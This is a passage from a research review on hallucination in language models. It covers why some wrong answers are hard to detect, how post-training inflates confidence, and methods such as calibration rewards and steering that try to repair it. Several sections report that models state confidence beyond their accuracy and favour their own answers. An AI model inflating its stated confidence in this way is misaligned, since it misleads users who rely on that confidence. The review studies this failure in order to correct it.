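This measure, the Jensen–Shannon divergence, is 0 if blocking changes nothing and 1 if the two sets have no token in common. With only two possible answers, the divergence is 0.53 if blocking cuts the favoured answer's probability from 90% to 10%, but only 0.01 if it cuts it from 90% to 80%.

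The researchers called a wrong answer an associated hallucination if its shift was above the average for correct answers, meaning that the answer depended heavily on the person's name, and an unassociated hallucination otherwise. They also used Wikipedia page views to divide the people into three groups by popularity. These are the results for Llama 3.

| Kind of answer | All people | Least popular | Most popular |
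|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 29% | 5% | 52% |
| Associated error | 11% | 1% | 14% |
| Unassociated error | 60% | 94% | 34% |

Llama 3 made far fewer errors about popular people than about the least popular people, but a larger share of those errors were associated (14 out of every 48, compared with 1 out of 95). Most errors about popular people were still unassociated.

### Which errors the detectors missed

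Cheang and colleagues then tested whether various signals could separate each kind of error from correct answers. For signals inside the model, they trained a probe (a small classifier that reads hidden states or attention) on 1,000 correct and 1,000 wrong answers and tested it on 200 of each. The table gives the AUROCs for Llama 3.

| Signal | Associated errors | Unassociated errors |
|---|---|---|
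| Hidden state at the person's name | 0.65 | 0.91 |
| Attention to the name | 0.58 | 0.92 |
| Hidden state at the last token | 0.69 | 0.93 |
| Token probability | 0.49 | 0.86 |
| Popularity of the person | 0.48 | 0.87 |
| Agreement among five samples | 0.62 | 0.84 |

Every signal detected unassociated errors well. Token probability detected associated errors no better than chance, so the model gave these errors about as much probability as its correct answers. The results for Mistral were similar.

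An overall AUROC would hide this weakness, because associated errors made up only 16% of Llama 3's errors. For token probability it would be about

$$0.16\times 0.49+0.84\times 0.86\approx 0.80$$

The researchers also trained the models to decline questions. In one version, the training examples paired 1,000 unassociated errors with refusals and left 1,000 correct answers unchanged. Llama 3 then declined 82% of new questions on which it had made unassociated errors, but only 28% of those on which it had made associated errors. That was about the same as the 29.5% it declined of those it had answered correctly.

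The other version paired refusals with associated errors instead, which raised the refusal rate for new associated errors only to 33%. Cheang and colleagues explain that the hidden states behind unassociated errors resemble one another because little information about the person reaches the last token, so a model can learn one rule that covers them all. The hidden states behind associated errors vary from person to person, as they do for correct answers, and share no such pattern.

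### How much the sorting decides

Some of the contrast comes from how the researchers sorted the errors. They counted an error as associated if it depended on the name more than the average correct answer did, but they compared both groups of errors with all correct answers, many of which must have fallen below that average. Strong dependence on the name tends to go with concentrated probabilities, so the sorting favored higher token probabilities among the associated errors and lower ones among the unassociated errors. If the researchers had split the correct answers at the same threshold and compared each group of errors with the correct answers on the same side of it, the two columns of AUROCs would probably have been closer together.

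Cheang and colleagues acknowledge that the sorting makes the attention results unsurprising, and they offer other checks. Disturbing the hidden states at the name or at the last token affected associated errors about as strongly as correct answers. The hidden states at the name were about equally large for associated errors and correct answers, but up to 5% smaller for unassociated errors in the middle layers. The sorting did not use these measurements directly, but they reflect the same process of recall, so they are not fully independent of the sorting.

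Dependence on a name also doesn't prove that the model has learned a false association with that person. A model asked for the father of an unknown Ivan Petrov might guess another Petrov. Blocking the name would change that guess a great deal, even though the model has learned nothing about the family. The study did not test stated confidence, which could behave differently from the signals in the table.

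### Associations that researchers built in

In *When Bias Pretends to Be Truth*, Wang, Dong and colleagues (2025) avoided the sorting problem by creating the associations themselves. They invented 20,000 people, each with a birth city, an employer and four other attributes, and trained small language models on biographies of half of them. With probability $\rho$, a person's surname determined an attribute, much as a surname ending in "-kov" suggests a Russian birthplace. Otherwise they drew the attribute at random.

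When $\rho$ was zero, some methods of detecting hallucinations worked well. As $\rho$ rose towards 0.9, both probes and methods based on token probability performed much worse. Training the models to say "I don't know" about unfamiliar people also became less effective. Models with a billion parameters did no better than models with 100 million.

Errors that nobody can detect are not necessarily a sign of overconfidence, though. Suppose that $\rho$ is 0.9 and an attribute has 100 possible values. A guess from the surname of a person the model has never met is right with probability

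$$0.9+0.1\times\tfrac{1}{100}\approx 90\%$$

A model that gave each such guess 90% confidence would be well calibrated. Its wrong guesses would have the same confidence as its right ones, so the AUROC for these guesses would be 0.5. Wang and colleagues also prove a similar theorem for a simplified setting in which some examples follow a pattern 99% of the time. Certain learners that generalise well remain confident about new examples of that type, so no fixed confidence threshold can catch the exceptions, though these are only 1% of such cases.

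A model is overconfident when the associations it relies on lead to wrong answers more often than its confidence implies. A test can cause this by favouring questions with surprising answers. SimpleQA probably does this to some extent because of how its questions were selected.

Wang and colleagues also used SimpleQA to look for the effect in newer models: GPT-5, DeepSeek V3, GPT-OSS-20B and Qwen3-30B. They measured the association between a question and a model's usual answer by dividing the number of Wikipedia articles that mention the names in both by the number that mention the names in either. When the association was stronger, the models stated higher confidence and their sampled answers agreed more.

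This is not an error in itself, because answers strongly linked to the question may also be right more often. But for GPT-OSS-20B and Qwen3-30B, whose internal workings researchers can inspect, every detection method got worse as the association got stronger, and most were barely better than chance in the group with the strongest links. This agrees with what Ni and colleagues found about films and songs, and it extends the main result of Cheang and colleagues to newer models without relying on their way of sorting errors. Shared Wikipedia articles, however, are only a rough guide to what a model has learned.

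### Confident errors about facts a model knows

A model can follow a wrong association even when it has learned the right answer. In *Trust Me, I'm Wrong*, Simhi, Itzhak and colleagues (2025) selected trivia questions that a model answered correctly every time when asked directly. They then put the same questions inside longer prompts, either a child's request for help with a school project or a dialogue between two students with a few spelling mistakes. When the answer changed to a wrong one, they measured the model's certainty by the probability of the answer's first token, that token's lead over the second most likely token, and how much repeated answers varied in meaning.

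The researchers set a threshold for each measure at the point that best separated right answers from wrong ones. On questions that the model could answer, between 10% and 40% of its wrong answers were still above the threshold, depending on the model, the prompt and the measure. The assistant models did worse on this than the base models. With the child's prompt, about 20% of the errors by the base version of Mistral 7B had a first-token probability of at least 0.5, while about 20% of the errors by the assistant version had a probability of at least 0.9. Gemma 2 did no better with 27 billion parameters than with 9 billion.

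The confident errors recurred across prompts more often than chance would predict. For Llama 3.1 8B on TriviaQA, 27% of the questions that produced a confident error with either prompt did so with both, compared with under 4% for random sets of errors of the same size.

The Alice and Bob prompt, however, hints that Bob will make mistakes. It describes Alice as the smarter of the two and says Bob only needs to pass a test, for which half marks are enough. A model continuing the dialogue may reasonably predict that Bob will get some answers wrong. Its high certainty would then be about what Bob would say rather than the correct answer. The child's prompt contains no such hint, so the errors it caused are better evidence.

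In the follow-up paper *HACK* (2025), Simhi, Gekhman and colleagues tested whether the models really had the knowledge. They adjusted the models' internal states in a way that should help only if the right answer is stored there. The adjustment removed up to 22% of the errors on questions the models could answer when asked plainly, but improved results on the other questions by less than 8%. In 9% to 43% of cases, the models gave a confident wrong answer despite having the knowledge.

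Something similar happens in a commercial model. *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2026) had models choose between two scientists, then asked separately about the fact that supported the right one and the fact that ruled out the other. In a setting labelled "Claude-low", Claude answered both separate questions correctly for 76% of the items, yet still chose the wrong scientist on 19% of those items. These mistakes made up 61% of its wrong choices. These figures imply an error rate of about 40% on the remaining items, roughly twice as high. The comparison did not measure Claude's confidence.

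Ruscio and Thompson (2026), in *On the Tip of the Tongue*, offer a partial explanation of how a model can contain the right answer and give another. They studied open models with up to 14 billion parameters, including the Qwen3 family. In a substantial fraction of the failures, they could detect the first token of the right answer in the middle layers, where it stood out from other answers to the same kind of question. At the end, though, another token had a higher score. The ratio of the two tokens' probabilities depends only on the gap between their scores:

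$$\frac{P(\text{right})}{P(\text{wrong})}=e^{\,z_{\text{right}}-z_{\text{wrong}}}$$

If the right token's logit is 2 points lower than the wrong token's, the wrong token is about 7 times as probable. Common words get higher logits by default, which may help a well-known wrong answer outscore an obscure right one.

In most of the models, raising the correct first token's score to a level typical of successful answers made it the top-scoring token in more than half of the failures. But most of the full answers were still wrong, so a detectable first token does not mean that the model had the whole answer ready.

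### Why invented names are easier to flag

Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad (2026), in *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models*, argue that a probe needs three categories: true, false and neither. A statement belongs in the third category if the model's knowledge supports neither the statement nor its opposite. An ordinary true-or-false probe must label such statements true or false. Even a score of 0.5 could mean either that the model lacks an answer or that the probe is poor.

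For statements of the third type, "neither," they made up places, drugs and words, with examples such as that the city of Staakess is in Marbate or that Alostat is a treatment for candigemia. They trained a separate probe for each category and combined the results into probabilities. Across 16 open models, they found a signal for "neither" that was distinct from the signals for true and false. The signals for true and false were also not mirror images of each other, contrary to the assumption behind many earlier probes.

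However, a probe trained on such statements could be detecting strange-looking words. *Does Bielik Know What It Doesn't Know?* (Brzezinka, 2026) controls for this by including real but obscure names. The study tested four Polish models of 1.5 to 11 billion parameters on athletes, cities, writers and musicians, with 42 famous, 42 obscure and 42 invented names of each type. Before a model began its answer, the way activity was spread over its neurons separated famous names from invented ones with an AUROC of 0.95 to 1.00. It separated famous names from obscure real ones just as well, so the signal did not depend on the names being invented.

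Familiarity was a poor guide to accuracy. The smallest model recognised famous athletes almost perfectly by this measure, but it described none of the 42 correctly in all five attempts. The largest model described 19 correctly every time. The marking was harsh, and a more lenient version raised the counts to 6 and 33. Among the famous athletes, familiarity could not reliably distinguish right answers from wrong ones. Comparing five sampled answers worked better, with an AUROC of up to 0.87.

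The models also barely used the signal. Of 2,520 answers about athletes, 1,680 concerned obscure or invented people, but the four models together declined only twice and hedged once. Brzezinka's results fit the idea that a base model learns to recognise names from its training text, while post-training determines whether it refuses when a name is unfamiliar.

An invented name is easier for a model to flag than a false claim about a familiar person, because the name has no associations. Features for known people stay inactive, little information reaches the last token, and probability spreads over many possible answers. A false claim about a familiar person fully activates the model's recall mechanisms. To reject the claim, the model must distinguish one relation from another, such as where Obama worked from where he was born, and recognising his name does not help with that.

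Models can still easily reject many false claims about familiar things. For example, the association between Peru and Lima as its capital is so strong that models easily reject Paris. Errors are more likely when the false association is strong and the true one is weak. This may also be why Kim and Kang's small models could reject answers taken from other questions, which usually have no association with the subject, but had difficulty rejecting plausible wrong answers, which often do.

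### Evidence of a signal for correctness

Cheang and colleagues asked whether models really know what they don't know, and concluded that they mostly don't. The results of two later studies are more encouraging. In *Generalizable Probes for Detecting Factual Correctness in LLMs*, Bhandari, M R and colleagues (2026) tried to stop their probe from relying on superficial clues such as an answer's length. They added the word "True" or "False" after each answer and trained the probe to detect whether that word was appropriate. Right and wrong answers appeared equally often with each word, so the probe could not determine this from the answer or the added word alone.

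The probes were trained only on TriviaQA, but they also worked to some extent on two other question sets, with AUROCs of 0.68 to 0.74 on one and 0.57 to 0.68 on the other. Bhandari and colleagues conclude that models carry a signal of correctness that transfers between tests. The signal was modest, and the three models were small, with 2 to 3 billion parameters.

However, their design does not rule out familiarity as the explanation. Suppose half the answers concern familiar subjects and 80% of these are right, while only 20% of the others are. A probe could approve "True" after answers about familiar subjects and "False" after the rest. It would be correct 80% of the time without any information about whether a particular answer was true. A probe could also use length, or anything else that correlates with correctness, in the same way.

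Jang, Lee and colleagues (2026) report stronger evidence in *Isolating a Language Model's Judgment with a Label-Free Subspace*. They showed models of 7 to 14 billion parameters an answer to a maths, science or trivia question, then asked whether it was correct. A simple probe of the hidden states had an AUROC of 0.741 at the end of the answer and 0.812 after the question about correctness. Asking the models to judge the answer evidently made more information available, which may help explain why P(True) can work.

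Changing how the model had to express its judgement disturbed the probe more than it changed the judgement itself. When the researchers asked whether the answer was *incorrect*, the probe's AUROC fell to 0.650. They then removed the part of the signal that varied with the instructions, and it recovered to 0.802. Pushing a model's internal state along the probe's direction also made it more likely to call an answer correct, so the signal was connected to what the model went on to say. (Whether it reaches the number a model states is a separate problem.)

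These results rule out the strongest version of the recall account, in which models have no usable information about correctness beyond familiarity. They are compatible with a weaker version because Jang and colleagues did not separate associated errors from unassociated ones. The best AUROCs that Cheang and colleagues obtained for Llama 3 were 0.93 for unassociated errors and 0.69 for associated ones. A detector with those scores would have an overall AUROC of 0.81 if the two kinds of error were equally common.

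## How post-training changes confidence, and attempts to repair it

Users see a model's replies, not what its internal states contain about the truth of an answer, and post-training shapes those replies. The best-known evidence that post-training can damage calibration comes from OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023). OpenAI tested GPT-4 on part of MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects, before and after post-training, and recorded the probability the model assigned to each lettered option. These probabilities closely matched how often the options were right before post-training, but matched much less well afterwards.

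GPT-4 kept its knowledge after post-training. The base and post-trained versions did equally well on average on the multiple-choice parts of a range of professional and school exams. On TruthfulQA, which tests whether models reject common misconceptions, the base model did only slightly better than GPT-3.5 but improved greatly after training with human feedback. However, OpenAI did not check whether that training data contained the test's questions. The calibration curves cover only MMLU, so they don't show whether the probabilities for misconceptions got better or worse.

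### Six open models in three states

In comparisons like this one, researchers usually give the base model plain text and the assistant a chat format, in which special markers separate the user's message from the assistant's reply. A difference in calibration could therefore come from the training or from the format. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense, 2026) separated the two. It tested a smaller and a larger version of each of Llama 3.1, Qwen3 and Gemma 3 on MMLU, measuring confidence by the token probabilities of the lettered options.

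| State | Llama 3.1 8B accuracy | Llama 3.1 8B ECE | Average ECE, six models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 62.8% | 0.066 | 0.062 |
| Post-trained, plain text | 68.8% | 0.118 | 0.193 |
| Post-trained, chat format | 69.1% | 0.167 | 0.220 |

Post-training alone raised ECE by 0.131 on average, and the chat format added another 0.027. Accuracy rose too, by about 5 points over the two steps. The total rise in ECE averaged 0.22 for the three smaller models but only 0.10 for the three larger ones. It was greatest for Gemma 3 4B, which ended with an accuracy of 58% and an ECE of 0.421, so its average confidence must have been close to 100%. (The paper describes scoring all four options, but Brier scores as high as Gemma's seem possible only if the table covers the favoured answer alone.)

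Base models were poorly calibrated by at least one measure. When the researchers asked for a percentage for each of the four options in turn, the base models had ECEs between 0.17 and 0.52. The post-trained models in chat format had ECEs between 0.41 and 0.71, so post-training made calibration worse by this measure.

The researchers then placed each option either in the assistant's earlier reply or in the user's message, and asked how likely it was to be correct. Models gave the same answer higher confidence when it appeared as their own. The average difference was 16 points for P(True), 18 for percentages and 27 for phrases. For GPT-5.2, it was 8, 11 and 22 points. This may help explain Claude Sonnet 4's very high confidence in HaluEval's ready-made answers.

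Since only one option can be right, confidence in the four should add up to 100%. When the options appeared as the model's own answers, the average total was between 198% and 315%, depending on how the researchers asked. Even if the right option always got 100%, the three wrong ones must have averaged at least

$$\frac{198-100}{3}\approx 33\%\quad\text{to}\quad\frac{315-100}{3}\approx 72\%$$

Exam writers choose wrong options that seem plausible, so these figures approximate confidence in plausible false claims. For answers presented as the user's, the same calculation gives at least 12% to 48%.

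### Two explanations

Training a model to predict text favours calibrated probabilities because the penalty is a proper scoring rule. The penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the correct next token. If 70% of passages continue with answer A and 30% with answer B, the model gets the lowest average penalty by assigning them probabilities of 70% and 30%.

Training on rewards has a different optimum. Suppose that a right answer earns 1 point, that A is right 70% of the time and B 30%, and that the model answers A with probability $x$. The average reward is

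$$0.7x+0.3(1-x)=0.3+0.4x$$

which is highest when $x=1$. The model should always answer A, so both its token probability and its sample agreement will rise towards 100%, even though A is right only 70% of the time. Developers often penalise a model for moving far from its starting point, which weakens this effect without reversing it.

*Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025) supports this explanation by comparing three versions of Mistral 7B: the base model, one that learned from example answers, and one that then also went through preference training. Preference training uses pairs of answers and makes the preferred one more probable relative to the other. The preference-trained model was significantly miscalibrated, while the other two, whose training used the text-prediction penalty throughout, were better calibrated. This suggests that preference training harms calibration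 more than learning from examples does, although the evidence comes from only one family of models.

*Restoring Calibration for Aligned Large Language Models*, by Xiao, Hou and colleagues, describes poor calibration as a universal issue across models and methods of preference training. According to Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues, the paper attributes this to "preference collapse", in which a model stops giving probability to alternative answers that might be correct. The paper's remedy is further training that combines practice in answering questions with a penalty on expected calibration error (ECE).

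The other explanation is that post-training rewards confident wording. In a common kind of post-training, people compare pairs of replies, and a reward model learns to predict which they prefer. Developers then train the assistant to get high scores from the reward model. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues cite research by Leng and colleagues showing that reward models often give higher scores to replies that express high confidence, whether or not they are correct. If "90% sure" scores better than "60% sure" for the same answer, the assistant learns to write the higher number.

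Preference collapse mainly explains inflated token probabilities and sample agreement, while biased reward models explain inflated stated confidence. Neither effect requires the claim to be plausible, but both can do more harm to uncertain claims, because a probability of 99% can rise by only one point. Kadavath and colleagues largely corrected the calibration of their post-trained models with a temperature of 2.5. With two options, the opposite adjustment, which raises each probability to the power 2.5 and rescales them to sum to 1, turns 80% into 97% but raises 99% by less than a point. Sharpening all probabilities in the same way could therefore leave a model well calibrated on common knowledge but badly overconfident about less certain claims.

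### Where the stated number comes from

Two studies from 2026 looked inside models for the source of stated confidence. In *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*, Miao and Ungar found that the internal activity that goes with stating high confidence is almost at right angles to the activity that goes with being right. They studied three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters. They had each model answer each question 50 times to measure its success rate, then trained a probe to predict that rate from the model's internal state before it began to answer. For the base version of Qwen2.5 7B, the predictions correlated at 0.80 with the actual success rates.

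The prompt changed how the two signals were related. Miao and Ungar also calculated a direction for each signal by subtracting the model's average internal state when the signal was low from its average when the signal was high. When they asked only for a confidence rating, the two directions agreed weakly, with a cosine similarity of up to 0.26. When they asked the model to rate its confidence and solve the problem in one reply, the similarity fell as low as −0.63. They call this "reasoning contamination" and recommend asking for the rating and the solution separately. But their combined prompt asks for the rating first, and they read the internal state before the model writes anything, so reasoning it had already done can't be the cause.

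Asking a model for its confidence separately from its answer doesn't always improve calibration. Meyer and colleagues found that DeepSeek Flash was better calibrated when it gave its confidence with its answer. Tian and colleagues found the same for GPT-3.5 on TriviaQA, where its expected calibration error was 0.068 when it gave the two together and 0.131 when it gave them separately.

In *Wired for Overconfidence*, Zhao, He and colleagues (2026) looked for the model components that raise stated confidence. They had small versions of Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.2 answer a question and then write a confidence from 0 to 99. When the answer was wrong, they replaced it in the transcript with the right one and measured how much the model's preference for high numbers over low ones changed. For the main analysis, they kept only cases where this preference fell sharply, meaning the model was much more confident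 in its own wrong answer than in the right one.

They traced the difference to a few components in the middle and late layers. Removing 3,000 of Qwen's 527,743 connections between components eliminated 75% to 79% of its preference for high numbers in these cases. Eight of the ten most important components for one set of questions were also in the top ten for the other two sets.

To test whether these components respond to truth, the researchers tried other replacements in Qwen's answers. For example, when Qwen had said that Henry Feilden was an architect (the right answer was "politician"), the replacements included a plausible wrong answer ("priest") and an unrelated phrase ("board game").

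| What replaced the model's wrong answer | Average change in preference for high numbers |
|---|---|
| The right answer | −8.50 |
| Another wording of the right answer | −8.24 |
| A plausible wrong answer | −7.71 |
| An unrelated phrase | −8.68 |

Replacing the model's answer with the correct one lowered confidence about as much as replacing it with nonsense. In these cases, confidence depended on whether the model had produced the answer itself. All the replacements appeared in the assistant's reply, so the model's preference for its own answers can't come only from the label that marks them as its own.

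This conclusion is limited because Zhao and colleagues set aside the cases in which substituting the truth raised confidence. When they analysed some of those cases separately, none of the ten most important components matched those in the main analysis. Some information about correctness may therefore reach the stated confidence by another route.

### Asking for a number

Stating a penalty for wrong answers can change which questions a model answers, but other repairs try to correct the confidence itself. The simplest is to ask for a number instead of relying on sample agreement. Tian and colleagues reported these ECEs for GPT-4:

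| Measure | TriviaQA | SciQ | TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sample agreement | 0.078 | 0.219 | 0.445 |
| One guess with a number | 0.024 | 0.201 | 0.350 |
| Four guesses with a number each | 0.041 | 0.056 | 0.198 |
| Phrases with fitted values | 0.056 | 0.028 | 0.082 |

The repair helped with the misconceptions tested by TruthfulQA but left a large error. Asking for one number removed about two thirds of the error on trivia but only about a fifth on TruthfulQA. It did not help every model. Claude 1's ECE on TruthfulQA rose slightly, from 0.432 to 0.440.

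The fitted phrases did best on TruthfulQA, but they had the advantage of being fitted on other questions from the same test. The researchers measured how often answers with a phrase such as "almost certain" were correct on those questions, and used that frequency as the phrase's value. Answers with the same phrase might be correct 50% of the time on misconceptions and 95% of the time on trivia, and users don't ordinarily say which kind of question they are asking.

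Tian and colleagues also measured how well confidence ordered the answers. They averaged the model's accuracy as it went from answering only the questions it was most confident about to answering all of them. On TruthfulQA, this average was 0.462 with sample agreement, 0.622 with one stated number and 0.619 with four guesses. Asking for a number seems to have improved the ordering. Asking for more guesses brought the stated confidence closer to GPT-4's low accuracy but did not improve the ordering further.

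### Presenting the answer as the user's

Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues used models' preference for their own answers to design a way to improve calibration without further training. After the model answers, the software puts the answer into a new user message and asks the model how likely that answer is to be correct. The table shows how much this lowered the average ECE compared with presenting the answer as the model's own.

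| Test | P(True) | Percentage | Phrase |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 0.098 | 0.179 | 0.261 |
| MMLU without listed options | 0.063 | 0.148 | 0.181 |
| GSM8K (maths problems) | 0.142 | 0.080 | 0.139 |
| TruthfulQA | 0.071 | 0.063 | 0.080 |

They too report results on misconceptions separately. The repair helped there, though mostly less than on the other tests, but it doesn't necessarily make a model better at recognising falsehoods. In the main MMLU test, three quarters of the answers the models rated were wrong, so just lowering every confidence rating would improve calibration. A model that gave every option 70% would have an ECE of 0.45. Giving every option 52% instead would reduce that to 0.27, but the model still couldn't tell right answers from wrong ones.

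The researchers plotted confidence separately for right and wrong answers and generally saw no clear difference between the two. Much of the gain therefore probably came from lowering confidence overall. On an easy quiz, where most answers are right, the same reduction could make a model underconfident.

### Steering the stated number

Miao and Ungar adjust a model's stated confidence separately for each question. They first use a probe to estimate, from the model's internal state, its chance of answering correctly. Then, while the model writes its confidence, they add a multiple of the "high confidence" direction to the internal state, choosing the multiple that should raise or lower the stated confidence to match the probe's estimate.

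On MATH, a set of competition problems, this steering reduced ECE from 0.149 to 0.037 for Llama 3.1 8B, from 0.351 to 0.033 for Mistral 7B and from 0.360 to 0.107 for Qwen2.5 7B. The stated confidence was an average over 50 samples. A developer who only wanted a good confidence estimate could display the probe's, which exists before the steering starts. Steering is more useful as evidence that a model can express the internal signal in its own words.

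The researchers could also shift stated confidence on TruthfulQA. Llama's average on the same questions fell from 52% to 39% when they steered it down and rose to 86% when they steered it up. Steering directions from base models also worked on the assistants built from them, so post-training had not removed the mechanism. But the researchers report improved calibration only for MATH, where a model can fail by making a mistake in a long solution. They do not show whether the probe gives suitably low estimates for popular misconceptions.

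Zhao and colleagues instead subtracted a fixed "overconfidence" direction from ten components, using the same adjustment for every question. At the best strength for each model and test, ECE fell as follows:

| Questions | Qwen2.5 3B | Llama 3.2 3B |
|---|---|---|
| PopQA (facts about people, places and works) | 0.492 → 0.111 | 0.570 → 0.020 |
| NQOpen (questions from Google searches) | 0.551 → 0.103 | 0.507 → 0.088 |
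| MMLU | 0.281 → 0.188 | 0.171 → 0.074 |

The lowest ECE did not always mean the most useful confidence. For Llama on PopQA, increasing the steering strength from 0.5 to 0.6 reduced ECE from 0.063 to 0.020 but raised the Brier score from 0.146 to 0.161. Since calibration improved, the worse Brier score must mean that the confidence scores became worse at separating right answers from wrong ones.

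The researchers also tested a much simpler correction, a curve that converts stated confidence into observed accuracy. They fitted it on half the questions and tested it on the other half. It had a lower ECE than the best steering in all four comparisons they give, for example 0.016 against 0.103 for Qwen on NQOpen. They say they did not aim to beat such methods and present steering as further evidence that they had found the right components. Their steering results cover different sets of questions but do not isolate plausible false claims.

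### Training with a reward for honest probabilities

If rewards cause some of the overconfidence, developers could change the rewards. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, trained a model to reason, give an answer, analyse its uncertainty and then state a confidence $q$. They call the method RLCR, for "reinforcement learning with calibration rewards". With $y=1$ for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, the reward is

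$$R=y-(q-y)^2$$

The usual reward for training reasoning models is just $y$, which ignores confidence. RLCR subtracts the Brier penalty. If an answer has a chance $p$ of being right, the expected reward is

$$p-\bigl[p(1-q)^2+(1-p)q^2\bigr]=p^2-(q-p)^2$$

The second term is zero only when $q=p$, so the model gets the most reward by reporting its confidence honestly. The remaining term, $p^2$, rises with $p$, so the model also does best by choosing the answer most likely to be right.

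The reward for correctness is essential because, with the Brier penalty alone, the model could do better by answering wrongly on purpose. An answer with a 60% chance of being right, stated with 60% confidence, would score −0.24 on average, while a deliberately absurd answer stated with 0% confidence would score 0. Some other proper scoring rules leave this problem in place even with the reward for correctness. With the logarithmic penalty, an answer with a 50% chance of being right, stated with 50% confidence, would score $0.5-0.69=-0.19$ on average, again less than the absurd answer.

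The researchers trained Qwen2.5 7B on 20,000 questions from a modified version of HotpotQA, which requires combining facts from several paragraphs. They removed some or all of the relevant paragraphs from two thirds of the questions. On standard HotpotQA, RLCR had an ECE of 0.03, compared with 0.37 for ordinary reward training, and accuracy was almost the same (62.1% against 63.0%). Most of the improvement came from the reward. Asking the ordinarily trained model to analyse its uncertainty reduced its ECE only to 0.34, while RLCR had an ECE of 0.09 even without the analysis.

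Results on other tests varied much more. The study does not report the implied confidence in this table, which was inferred by assuming that RLCR was overconfident throughout the three hardest tests and underconfident throughout the two easiest.

| Test | RLCR accuracy | ECE, ordinary reward | ECE, RLCR | Implied RLCR confidence | AUROC, RLCR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA | 12% | 0.88 | 0.34 | 46% | 0.60 |
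| GPQA (very hard science) | 42% | 0.60 | 0.16 | 58% | 0.55 |
| MATH-500 | 45% | 0.61 | 0.19 | 64% | 0.72 |
| TriviaQA | 61% | 0.38 | 0.06 | 55–67% | 0.73 |
| GSM8K | 86% | 0.20 | 0.20 | 66% | 0.74 |
| CommonsenseQA | 91% | 0.09 | 0.30 | 61% | 0.73 |

RLCR's accuracy was 79 points higher on the easiest test than on the hardest, but its confidence was only about 15 points higher. It answered about 44% of the modified HotpotQA questions and 62% of the standard ones correctly, and its confidence on other tests stayed close to that range. It seems to have learned roughly how often it succeeded in training, along with some ability to tell which answers were better. On SimpleQA, its Brier score of 0.24 was worse than the 0.11 it would have got by stating 12% confidence in every answer.

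RLCR's worse ECE on CommonsenseQA is partly misleading. As Damani and colleagues point out, the ordinarily trained model gave 85% to 100% confidence on every test, which happened to suit CommonsenseQA because that test was easy for it. Its AUROC on CommonsenseQA was 0.50, against 0.73 for RLCR. Still, RLCR made the model underconfident about questions it almost always got right.

The researchers did not test popular misconceptions or report results for plausible false claims separately. The most relevant results are for SimpleQA and GPQA, where RLCR's confidence was worst at distinguishing right answers from wrong ones.

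One example shows a possible reason. Asked who won the Oceanography Society's Jerlov Award in 2018, the RLCR model wrongly answered "Dr. David W. Schiedek", with 25% confidence. The ordinarily trained model gave another wrong name with 100% confidence. The RLCR model's confidence was far better, but its written analysis based the doubt partly on the name not being well known in oceanography. That would not be grounds for doubting a wrong answer that named a famous oceanographer.

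*RL-ARC* (2026), a successor, also combines correctness with the Brier penalty, but it uses the model's stated confidence in its reasoning as well as in its final answer. Rating the reasoning could help when it contains a mistake the model can detect. But if the model simply recalls a false association, both ratings may depend on that recall.

In *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence*, Cacioli (2026) trained Gemma 3 4B on examples of the confidence it should state, without using rewards. The model answered each of 2,000 trivia questions ten times, and its target confidence ranged from 5% if no answers were correct to 95% if all ten were. The preregistered version kept only questions whose most common answer was correct, so almost all the remaining examples had high confidence targets. AUROC fell from 0.554 to 0.509 after this training.

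An exploratory second attempt used all 2,000 questions and raised AUROC to 0.774. But the model stated 5% confidence about half the time and 95% nearly all the rest of the time. Answers given 5% confidence were right 22% of the time, and those given 95% were right 77% of the time. Accuracy on trivia also fell by 7.5 points.

Cacioli reports results separately by difficulty, though not for plausible false claims. The repair lowered AUROC on questions that the model had answered correctly four to seven times out of ten. Only 15% of the training questions had a mixture of right and wrong answers, so there were few examples of middling confidence to learn from. The repair helped the model distinguish questions it usually got right from those it usually got wrong, but it didn't make the model better at expressing doubt about those in between.

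### When true and false recall look alike

An internal accuracy signal can correct overconfidence about a group of answers even if it can't separate the true ones from the false ones. But the correction may fail on a different kind of question. Suppose a probe is trained on answers about familiar people, 80% of which are right. It would still assign 80% confidence to similar-looking answers about popular myths, even if only 40% of those were right.

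Zhao and colleagues' steering has a related weakness. It subtracts the same direction from every answer, so it adds no information about any particular answer.

Miao and Ungar's method can do better if the probe detects more than familiarity. Jang and colleagues found evidence of a signal for correctness, which suggests this is possible, but Cheang and colleagues' results suggest the benefit would be limited. Even if stated confidence perfectly followed their best probe of Llama 3, a correct answer would get higher confidence than an associated error only about 69% of the time.
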